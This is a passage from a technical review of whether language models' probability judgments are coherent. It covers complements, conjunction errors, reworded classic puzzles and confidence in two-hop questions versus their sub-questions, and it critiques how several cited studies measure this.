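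Anchoring would explain how an irrelevant number creates incoherence. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.40 and its complement 0.60, but the figure of 70% pulls each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

One of the two notes with the largest effects is harder to interpret. In it, the person admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%. If a model gets this note with a question about an event in one session and a question about its complement in another, it has different evidence each time and could reasonably raise both probabilities a little. The coffee and battery notes are fairer tests because they contain no information about either event.

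### GPT-5 compared with people

Newer models can do very well on complements. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used judgments from 553 Americans, who each gave 78 probabilities shortly before the 2020 presidential election for Donald Trump or Joe Biden winning particular states and combinations of states. The researchers asked GPT-5 the same questions in 553 sessions, each time telling it to answer as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

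| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 for the two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Distance from 1 for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A or B" rated below A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| "A and B" rated above A or B | 58.5% | 18.8% |

The near-perfect results for complements don't show that GPT-5 would be as coherent in separate conversations. To imitate human memory, Imannezhad and colleagues kept the last seven questions and answers in the model's context. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 had access to all its earlier answers in that group. If it had given Trump 70% in Ohio, it could subtract that from 100% to get Biden's 30%. The human participants also answered these questions in one block, but their totals were still off by 25 percentage points on average.

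GPT-5's remaining errors on "or" and "and" were correlated across sessions (0.97), while the correlation among people was 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that both kinds of error have a common mechanism. They note that the errors resemble those of an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which the order of considering two events affects their probability.

Complements offer a simpler explanation for why the two error rates are nearly equal. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the negation of "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". If GPT-5 gives these two statements probabilities that add up to 1, as it does for single states, then whenever it rates Trump's "or" too low, it also rates Biden's "and" too high, and each error of one kind comes with an error of the other.

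More recent models also pass simple checks in separate conversations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short sets of records such as a fault-inspection log. Each model judged the probability of each possible cause in a separate call. For all seven, the median sum of these probabilities was within 0.02 of 1. Potash left out cases with true probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, so saturation doesn't explain the result. Larger inconsistencies appeared only when a model had to reason through something the records didn't state.

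These models reasoned before answering, unlike Qwen in the test by Li and colleagues. The tasks also differed. A model can calculate the answers to many of Potash's questions from the records, but it has no such calculation for tomorrow's stock return. A model that calculates each answer correctly will be coherent without comparing its answers.

### Beliefs or readouts?

A model's responses may not correspond to any beliefs it has, as Andrews and Sarkar point out.

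This is a serious problem for tests that use the probabilities of ordinary words. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. One test compares the probability of "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and after "A golden retriever is not a". The word should be a plausible continuation of exactly one of these phrases.

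The raw token probabilities can't serve as probabilities that a statement is true, because many words compete for the same place. After "A computer is not an", one small model gave "airplane" only 0.0055, though it is a perfectly sensible continuation. Richardson and colleagues therefore raise each probability according to how many plausible continuations there are. If the adjusted values for the two sentences are a and b, and the two are treated as independent, the probability that exactly one continuation is valid is:

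a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)

A pair passes if this exceeds 0.5, which happens only when one value is above 0.5 and the other below. Between 16% and 23% of pairs passed, depending on the model. In the rest, the models rated both continuations plausible or both implausible, much like Qwen's 196 pairs of "no" answers.

Another test by Richardson and colleagues shows why such failures may be weak evidence about a model's beliefs. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as plausible as "dog". The largest Gemma 3 model they tested passed this test on 45% of examples, and the smallest on 80%. The larger models gave more probability to the specific word and less to the general one. But "dog" is the more natural way to finish the sentence, so giving it a higher probability doesn't show that a model lacks the belief that dogs are mammals. Richardson and colleagues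 warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Qwen3.8-27B is a cleaner test case because both readouts use the same questions about truth. With the first-token readout, the model usually errs by rejecting both a statement and its negation, and the sums are 0.26 too low on average. With stated probabilities, it usually errs by accepting both, and the sums are 0.05 too high on average. Both readouts use the same weights and items, so at least one must misrepresent any beliefs the model has.

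Qwen might have one coherent belief that each readout distorts. Suppose its underlying probabilities are 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for the negation. A readout bias toward "no" that halves the odds of "yes" would change these to 0.54 and 0.18, which add up to 0.72. A bias toward "yes" that doubles the odds would change them to 0.82 and 0.46, which add up to 1.28.

But a fixed lean can't be the whole explanation, because its effect should almost vanish when the model is confident. With beliefs of 0.97 and 0.03, halving the odds lowers the total only from 1 to 0.96. Qwen's first-token pairs were off by 0.27 even when the readout gave a label a probability close to 0 or 1. The error also depends heavily on the label. It was 0.48 for "entailment" but about 0.11 for "contradiction". The distortion therefore varies between questions, and the model may have no coherent belief to recover from this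 readout.

The stated probabilities aren't a reliable guide to such a belief either, because seven in ten of them were exactly 0.05 or 0.95. This saturation hides small errors, since a pair with one of each adds up to 1, which is why only 12% of pairs were off by more than 0.1. It also makes the remaining errors very large. When the model writes 0.95 for both, the total is 1.90.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if language models have beliefs, it is unclear what it would mean for them to hold a belief to a certain degree. Without degrees of belief, a model has nothing inside it that the rules of probability could apply to. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews points out that a model can answer in many roles, and that it isn't clear whether its probabilities as a weather forecaster should agree with those it gives in another role. Andrews therefore recommends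 testing coherence within a single role.

Either way, a program that uses Qwen's first-token readout to flag claims whose probability of being false exceeds 0.5 may flag a claim under one wording of the question but not under another. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different kinds of question in one decision rule. Kim and Kang recommend testing confidence scores under the exact prompt that will be used, because in their experiments a change in the preceding text shifted the gap between stated and token confidence by about as much as the gap itself.

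## How language models judge conjunctions

The probability that every step in a chain of thought is right is the probability of a conjunction: step 1 is right, and step 2 is right, and so on. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran an early systematic test of how models judge conjunctions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023.

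The test had 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "foggy" and "wet". The rest were forecasts, such as cities banning fossil-fuel vehicles and a third of new cars being electric. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths used these probabilities to calculate the same sums that Costello and Watts had used with people, which all equal zero if the probabilities are coherent.

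No model was fully coherent, but in both model families the larger model had smaller errors. The errors followed the same pattern as people's. They grew as plus signs increasingly outnumbered minus signs in a sum, which would happen if something pulled every estimate toward one half. Such a pull matters most for unlikely events, and many conjunctions are unlikely. If it moves each estimate a fifth of the way to one half, an event with probability 0.20 gets 0.26, but a conjunction with probability 0.04 gets 0.13, more than three times its true probability.

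The pattern doesn't show what causes the pull. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce it, with errors of 0, 0.5 and 1 for sums with zero, one and two more plus signs than minus signs. Zhu and Griffiths make the same point about people, but reply that people don't give the same answer to every question.

They also asked each question five times, sampling each answer from the model's learned probabilities. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a plot of variance against average forms an inverted U. Human judgments show the same pattern, but this similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because variation from any source has to shrink near the ends of the scale. For example, five probabilities that average 0.02 can't include one above 0.10.

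Zhu and Griffiths explain both results with the Bayesian sampler, in which people combine a few imagined cases with a prior. A language model predicts the next token from the preceding text. If θ is the underlying probability of the event, its prediction can be written as an average over the possible values of θ:

p(number given question) = ∫ p(number given θ) × p(θ given question) dθ

The last factor is the posterior over θ given the question, and its prior can pull the answer toward the middle. The argument assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which Zhu and Griffiths admit may not hold for tokens. It also assumes that the model reports θ accurately. They present the link as a conjecture and acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from Costello and Watts's noise model.

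Newer models make fewer of these errors. In the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule about a third as often as people did. It rated the conjunction above both of its parts in only 0.5% of its errors, compared with 37% of human errors. To check whether GPT-5 did well only because it knew the result of the 2020 election, the researchers also asked it about the 2028 election, and its error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.9%.

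### Problems a model has read about

The Linda problem has been in print since 1983, usually with the answer and an explanation. A model that picks "bank teller" may be applying the conjunction rule or recalling the answer, and its choice doesn't show which.

The same doubt applies to other classic questions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models ten questions that psychologists had used to show errors in people's beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. This improvement could come from better reasoning or from better recall of the psychology literature.

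Changing the wording helps separate these explanations. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the original conjunction problem and an edited version. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 runs and the edited version incorrectly in all 500.

Both versions asked whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. The occupation alone is always at least as probable, so it was the correct option in both. Repeating the familiar answer would therefore have worked on the edited version, but Jev gave the correct option there an average probability of less than 3%. The paper doesn't include the two wordings, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal.

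The 1,000 runs are also less evidence than they seem, because Jev gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question, so the runs in effect compare only two questions. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the topic, the wording, the language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses, slightly worse than guessing. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

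Rewording doesn't always cause failure. Jev also answered adapted versions of three trick questions correctly every time. But its success on the original conjunction problem is weak evidence of how it will judge a new one.

Recall can also lead a model to the wrong answer when a familiar problem has changed. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 86.7% of the originals but only 59.8% of the edited versions. In 22 cases, it gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

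One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color, and the standard proof uses a quantity that no meeting changes. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. o1 correctly answered "yes", but it reused the standard proof. It showed that the proof rules out every color except maroon, and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon.

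That conclusion doesn't follow, because a result can be impossible for another reason. Someone who checked only the written calculations might give every step a high probability and miss the faulty inference.

Memory of the original puzzles causes only some of the failures on the easy versions. Malek and colleagues also put the easy versions of 64 puzzles in new settings, such as football fans instead of chameleons. o1's accuracy rose from 50% to 59%, still below its 77% on the originals. The newer o3 scored 75% on the easy versions and 80% in the new settings.

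### From "each is probable" to "both are probable"

Henry Kyburg used the term "conjunctivitis" for the inference from "A is probable" and "B is probable" to "A and B is probable". A person makes this inference when they trust a chain of reasoning because each step looks likely to be correct. It is one of thirteen patterns in the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, which has 14,320 short questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". The 29 models had their lowest average accuracy on this pattern, at 43% including negated questions.

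The benchmark also includes the valid reverse inference, from "A and B are probably both true" to "A is probably true". A model that handles conjunctions correctly should reject the original inference and accept the reverse. The table shows how often some of the models did so when the question wasn't negated.

| Model | Rejects "probably both": two people, one activity | Rejects "probably both": one person, two activities | Accepts "probably A" from "probably both" |
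|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 94% | 23–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90–98% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the question was about the first or second person named. GPT-5.4 mini appears to avoid the fallacy, but it also often says "no" to the valid inference. Aya Expanse often says "yes" to both. To account for such biases across the whole benchmark, Hasan and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower figure. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the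 best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

The low scores in the middle column may partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark. The premises in the printed example are that Savir will probably attend an event and that he will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at that event, he can't give it without attending, so the probability that he does both equals the probability that he gives the presentation, which is stated to be high. Sonnet's lower score could therefore reflect sensible background knowledge. The example with two people at a party has no such link, so accepting the inference there is harder to defend.

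Steps in a solution can depend on each other in the same way, so when each step is probably right, it is sometimes also probable that all of them are. If the dependence is unknown, the sum rule for doubts gives the probability each step needs to guarantee that the whole chain has a probability above one half. If the steps are equally probable, each needs a probability above 0.75 in a chain of two, 0.90 in a chain of five, and 0.975 in a chain of twenty.

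### Knowing the rule, applying it and giving numbers that obey it

A model might state the conjunction rule but fail to apply it to a new question. It might also follow the rule when it sees both events together, but break it when asked about each one separately. The tests provide different amounts of evidence about each of these abilities.

None of these tests measures only whether a model can state the conjunction rule. The original Linda problem comes closest, because texts about it usually explain the rule too. Jev's edited problem and the questions about "probably" test whether a model can apply the rule when the prompt contains everything it needs. The models had little or no chance to reason before answering, because Jev is built for quick decisions and Hasan and colleagues turned off chain of thought where they could. Their failures may therefore be weak evidence of what a model can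 do when it reasons first.

Filbry and colleagues compared questions asked together with questions asked separately. Some questions were about nested events, where one event can happen only if the other does. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%. This breaks the conjunction rule, because "at least 75%" means the same as "at least 70%, and also at least 75%".

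When models answered each question in a separate conversation, most broke each rule tested in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures also cover complements and reworded questions, and only ten of the 30 scenarios had nested events. The test is also strict, because each nested scenario has six events, which make 15 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order counts as a violation, however small the difference. Even so, the drop suggests that these models can apply the rule when they see their earlier answers, and that answers given separately often don't come from one set of probabilities.

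GPT-5's answers about the election show how a model can give coherent probabilities for combinations of events and still break the conjunction rule. Its probabilities for the four possible results in two states added up to almost exactly 1. Suppose it gives 0.40 to Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, 0.02 to him winning only Ohio, 0.38 to only Missouri, and 0.20 to neither. These answers imply a probability of 0.42 that he wins Ohio. If the model had earlier given 0.38 to Trump winning Ohio, it has now rated a win in both states as more probable than a win in Ohio.

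Every conjunction error in such a set must come from a conflict between the joint answers and the earlier single-state answers, because a joint probability can't exceed the single-state probability that the joint answers imply. GPT-5's context included only its last seven answers, so it no longer contained the single-state answers when most of the questions about two states were asked.

The same thing can happen when a model rates the steps of a solution first and the whole solution later. If it rates everything in one conversation, it has to apply the rule to numbers it can see. If a program asks about each step and the whole solution in separate requests, the model has to give consistent numbers without seeing its other answers. Being able to state the rule isn't enough in either case. A model needs none of these abilities to solve a problem without giving probabilities, but it needs them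 to decide how far to trust its own chain of reasoning.

A model can also obey the conjunction rule and still give the wrong probability for a conjunction. For the earlier chain of five steps, each with a conditional probability of 0.95, the rule allows any value up to 0.95, but the correct value is the product, 0.774. To test whether a model gets the product right, researchers must also ask it for the conditional probabilities.

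Potash did so with the law of total probability, which adds up two conjunctions:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven frontier models. Their persistent errors were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the models reasoned. These errors were also a sign that the probabilities were wrong, not just inconsistent.

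## Two-step questions compared with their sub-questions

"Who was First Lady when World War II ended?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, that Harry Truman was president at the time and that his wife was Bess Truman. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) use this question as an example in *Operadic consistency*.

Two-hop questions allow the most direct comparison of step and answer probabilities. Each hop is itself a question, so researchers can separately measure a model's confidence in its answers to each hop and to the whole question, then check whether the three values are consistent.

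### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

A model can answer both sub-questions correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this in GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model fails this way, and confirms that newer models have it too.

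In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered at least 19 of 20 questions correctly on each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full two-hop questions. A typical mistake was to stop after the first hop, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failures of this kind in up to 18% of cases.

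Whether such a failure is incoherent depends on the model's confidence in each hop. If a model assigns 0.9 to Truman, and 0.9 to Bess given Truman, coherence requires it to assign Bess at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as the answer to the whole question. That leaves at most 0.19 for all other answers, so a model that ranks one of them first is incoherent. If it assigns 0.6 to each hop, the minimum for Bess is 0.36, and another answer could be more probable without incoherence. Counts of right and wrong answers don't distinguish these two cases.

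### Comparing three confidences

Matta and colleagues compared confidences instead of answers. They took two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-hop questions about facts in Wikipedia, and had a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, answer each one 16 times. They then compared three numbers:

- w, the highest confidence in any answer to the whole question
- p, the confidence in the correct answer to the first hop
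- s, the highest confidence in any answer to the second hop, when the question includes the correct first answer

In the First Lady example, p is the model's confidence in "Truman", s is its confidence in its best answer to "Who was Harry Truman's wife?", and w is its confidence in its answer to the whole question. Matta and colleagues reason that the product rule requires w = p × s, and they measure how far w is from that product. They also reason that w can't be higher than s, because a question that supplies the first answer is easier than the whole question.

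They used three readouts: a stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among the 16 samples. They also tested each one on 1,500 single-hop factual questions.

| | Stated confidence | P(True) | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions: average gap between w and p × s | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Single-hop questions: average distance from 1 of the summed confidences in different answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
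| Single-hop questions: calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Single-hop questions: chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Measured by sample agreement, confidence was higher for the whole question than for its second hop in 31.0% of cases. With the saturated readouts, the rate was as low as 4.9%.

Stated confidence had by far the smallest gap on two-hop questions, but only because it saturates near 1. On single-hop questions, the confidences in different answers to the same question should add up to 1, but their total was off by about 5 on average. A total can fall short by at most 1, so this average must come mostly from totals that were far too high, as when a model gives nearly 1 to each of six different answers. Stated confidence also did little better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

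Taking the highest of 16 values adds to the saturation. Suppose a model states a confidence of at least 0.95 on one attempt in five. If the attempts are independent, the highest of 16 is at least 0.95 in 97% of cases.

P(True) is saturated too, but its gap is large, probably because its values cluster at both ends of the scale. If the correct first answer gets a value near 0 and the whole question gets a value near 1, the gap is almost 1. Saturation can therefore hide incoherence or exaggerate it. Sample agreement uses the whole scale, so its gap of 0.257 and violation rate of 31.0% are the most informative results in the study.

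### A coherent model that fails the test

The comparison is flawed because p is the model's confidence in the correct first answer, and the model may favor a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked who was president of the United States when World War II ended. It gives a probability of 0.9 to Franklin Roosevelt, who died a few months earlier, and 0.1 to Harry Truman, the correct answer. The model is certain that Roosevelt's wife was Eleanor. When asked for Truman's wife, it gives 0.4 to its best answer, Bess, and 0 to Eleanor.

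The model should then give Eleanor a probability of 0.9 as the answer to the whole question. The model is wrong about history, but all its probabilities fit one distribution. In Matta and colleagues' test, however, w is 0.9 and p × s is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the gap is 0.86. The model also breaks the second rule, because 0.9 is higher than 0.4.

The law of total probability gives the correct relationship. Let a be the model's answer to the whole question, so that w is its probability. Let q be the probability of a given the correct first answer, and r its probability given that the first answer is something else. Then:

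w = p × q + (1 − p) × r

Matta and colleagues' product omits the last term, which covers every route through a wrong first answer. It also replaces q with s, although the best answer to the second hop may not be the model's answer to the whole question. For a coherent model, the difference between the two sides is therefore:

w − p × s = (1 − p) × r − p × (s − q)

In the example, q is 0 and r is 1, so the difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.86. The difference is always zero if the model is certain of the correct first answer. Otherwise, it is zero only if the two terms on the right are equal.

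The same equation shows when a coherent model gives the whole question more confidence than the second hop. This happens exactly when:

(1 − p) × (r − s) > p × (s − q)

The left side (0.54 in the example) is the probability the answer gains from wrong first answers, and the right side (0.04) is the probability it loses if the first answer is Truman.

It is still possible to test coherence with only w, p and s. The best answer to the second hop has a probability of at least p × s as an answer to the whole question, so w can't be lower than that. Since q is at most s and r is at most 1, w also has an upper limit:

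p × s ≤ w ≤ p × s + (1 − p)

If the question has enough possible answers, any three probabilities that satisfy these limits fit some distribution, so the limits are the exact condition for coherence. They allow a gap as large as 1 − p, the probability the model gives to first answers other than the correct one. In the example, w can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.94. If the model instead gave Truman 0.9, the limits would be 0.36 and 0.46, and a confidence of 0.9 in Eleanor would be incoherent.

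Matta and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that answering the whole question correctly means answering both hops correctly, but this holds only in the actual world, where the first answer is Truman. A probability has to cover every possibility that the model hasn't ruled out, including one in which Roosevelt lived to see the end of the war. In that case, "Eleanor" is the correct answer to the whole question whoever Truman's wife was. Matta and colleagues are right that the product rule still applies when the questions are asked in separate prompts, just as it applies to a person who discusses rain in one conversation and cold rain in another.

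### What the 31% shows

In 31.0% of cases, the model's samples agreed more about the whole question than about its second hop. Some of these cases are probably real contradictions, but the figure doesn't show how many. Matta and colleagues could have counted the cases outside the exact limits, since they measured w, p and s for each question, but they report only average gaps and violation rates. The share of contradictions could exceed 31%, because some contradictions satisfy the second rule. For instance, if p and s are both 0.9 and w is 0.5, w is below s as required, but also below the minimum of 0.81.

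Wrong first answers are likely to be common in this test. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models MuSiQue questions without letting them look anything up. Qwen3-32B, a relative of Matta and colleagues' main model, answered 16.0% correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% correctly. When Qwen3-32B answered the sub-questions one at a time, it reached the correct final answer only 19.9% of the time, so it must have got at least one sub-question wrong in about four out of five cases, though not always the first.

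Small samples can also produce violations. Suppose a model is certain of the correct first answer and gives a particular final answer 80% of the time, whether it is asked the whole question or only the second hop. With 16 samples of each, that answer appears more often for the whole question 41% of the time by chance. Sampling noise also inflates the measured gap. If p and s are both 0.8 and w is 0.64, the true gap is zero, but the measured gap averages about 0.13, half of what Matta and colleagues found. Chance matters less when the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

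Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise isn't responsible, because raising the number of samples from 4 to 16 exposed more inconsistency. But they measured that inconsistency between confidences on paraphrased questions, and they don't report how the gap between w and p × s changed.

Matta and colleagues exclude attempts in which the model declines to answer or runs out of space, which can also raise confidence in the whole question. If 12 of 16 attempts at the whole question are excluded and the other four agree, its confidence is 1. If the second hop gets 16 answers and 12 agree, its confidence is only 0.75, so the question counts as a violation.

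More confidence after learning the first answer isn't necessarily an improvement. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Lathkar's finding that when models look up documents to answer multi-hop questions, confirming one intermediate fact could make confident wrong answers more common until the model had all the evidence.

### Chain of thought and preference training

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the average gap of a small model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.244 to 0.144. The law of total probability may explain the reduction. If the model writes down a president before naming a wife, it picks a first answer in each attempt and continues from it. Over many attempts, the share of each final answer is the average of how often it follows each first answer, weighted by how often the model picks that first answer. These shares are coherent if the model picks and continues from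 each first answer as it would when asked about the hops separately.

Writing out the steps can't remove the part of the gap that comes from wrong first answers. A model that usually writes "Roosevelt" at the first step will usually answer "Eleanor", so its sampled answers will still be far from the product for Truman. This may be one reason Matta and colleagues' main model has a gap of 0.257 even though it reasons before every answer.

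Matta and colleagues also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that had further preference training, in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. The further-trained version had a 15% larger gap. Its sample agreement no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with the score falling from 0.591 to 0.498.

The 15% increase could easily be chance. Matta and colleagues used a subset of 200 questions per task for these comparisons, but far fewer seem to have been included in the results. Across five models, the whole question got more confidence than its second hop in 14.3% to 40.0% of cases, and the standard errors of these rates correspond to samples of only 14 to 40 questions per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama had an average gap of 0.286, so a 15% increase would be about 0.04, which is roughly one standard error if 39 questions were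 included. The drop of 0.10 with chain of thought is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single model.

### Are sample frequencies beliefs?

Matta and colleagues treat sample agreement as belief, so they have to assume that how often the model gives an answer at the chosen temperature equals the model's probability that the answer is correct. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with the probability it assigns to that token, and lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly.

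Agreement depends heavily on temperature. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 reduced a forecasting model's agreement with itself from 66% to 30%. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%. If the model has one degree of belief in each answer, agreement can match that degree of belief at no more than one temperature.

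Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which can make coherent probabilities look incoherent. For a single token, this temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each question, and at a temperature of 1 it gives 0.8 to the likelier answer on each hop and 0.64 to the likelier answer to the whole question. These numbers satisfy the product rule, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At a temperature of 0.5, each 0.8 becomes 0.94 and the 0.64 becomes 0.76. Coherence would now require the answer to the whole question to have a probability of at least 0.89, the new product of the hops. Longer answers change in more complicated ways, but lowering the temperature doesn't generally preserve the product rule.

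Some models' answer frequencies behave like calibrated confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. When base models, which have only learned to predict text, answered directly, the agreement among each model's answers closely matched its accuracy across four sets of math and factual questions.

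Their explanation starts from how these models learn. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by giving that answer less often on all such questions. Training should remove errors like this if they are easy to correct. To correct them, though, the model must be able to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer.

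This explanation doesn't cover models with preference training, because they no longer learn only to predict text. It also doesn't cover chain of thought on hard problems, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the steps. Consistent with these limits, preference-trained models were mostly overconfident in the experiments, while base models that reasoned through math problems gave answers that varied too much across attempts. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it came up in only a modest share of attempts.

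Matta and colleagues' main model reasons before answering, was trained on more than text prediction and ran at a temperature of 0.5, so it has none of the features that Nakkiran and colleagues associate with calibrated frequencies. Matta and colleagues reply that the numbers can't be used as probabilities whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or its samples are unfaithful, and this is true of numbers outside the exact limits.

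### Tests that avoid the problem of wrong first answers

A coherence test can avoid the problem by using fixed claims instead of open questions. "Truman was president when the war ended, and Bess was his wife" is false if Roosevelt was president when the war ended. Its probability must therefore equal the probability of the first part times the probability of the second given the first, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes such a check. It compares a model's forecasts for P, for Q given P, and for both together, and measures how much a bettor could be sure to gain from them whatever the outcome.

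Potash's test of the law of total probability includes multi-hop claims of this kind. He had a language model split real claims into sub-claims and replace every name with an invented one, so that the models being tested couldn't answer from memory. One claim is that the publisher Ostrander & Pell has its headquarters in the Halvard Building, that it publishes Corwin Ashby, and that Ashby writes about subjects such as the Cold War. Potash gave the models reports on these sub-claims from sources of varying reliability. In separate calls, the models judged the whole claim, the linking sub-claim that the publisher publishes Ashby, the whole claim given that the linking sub-claim is true, and the whole claim given that it is false.

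In this example, the correct probability is 0.487 for the linking sub-claim and 0.939 for the whole claim given that the sub-claim is true. The whole claim cannot be true if the sub-claim is false, so its overall probability is 0.487 × 0.939 ≈ 0.46.

The table shows the average difference, in log-odds, between each model's direct judgment and the value implied by its other judgments. Near a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table also covers a version of the test that splits each claim by whether one of the sources is careful.

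| Model | Reliability given in numbers | Reliability given in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.012 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.230 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.109 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.169 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.368 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.376 | 0.798 |

The best models are nearly coherent when they can calculate the answer from numbers, but every model does worse with verbal descriptions such as "almost always correct". Haiku's average of 0.798 is as large as the difference between 50% and 69%.

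Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate lasting contradictions from answers that change with the wording. Across all his tasks that involve an unstated fact, GLM and Gemini had the same average difference, 0.26. After he removed the effect of wording, GLM's difference was 0.11, which could be due to chance. Gemini's was 0.28, which probably isn't. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

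The models don't all overrate multi-hop claims. When reliability was given in numbers, Haiku's direct judgments of these claims were on average 0.22 higher than its other judgments implied. Gemini's were 0.32 lower than implied when reliability was given in words.

For open questions, researchers can avoid the problem by using the model's own first answer. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) replaced intermediate steps with a model's own results for those steps and checked whether its final answer stayed the same. Versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 often gave a different one. Bottman and colleagues do the same with two-hop questions. If a model says that Roosevelt was president when the war ended, they ask it who Roosevelt's wife was and compare that answer with its direct answer to the whole question. The model passes if it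 says "Eleanor" both times, even though that answer is wrong.

Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models without built-in reasoning on four sets of questions. Models whose answers to the full questions agreed more often with their answers to the sub-questions were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. On MuSiQue, the correlation between accuracy and agreement among repeated samples for the same question was only 0.43, perhaps because a model can repeat a confident mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

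Even strong models often give different answers when they answer a two-step question directly and when they work through its sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues found that consistency on MuSiQue reached only 59.7% among the most accurate models. They checked every breakdown into sub-questions by hand, so faulty breakdowns shouldn't explain the differences.

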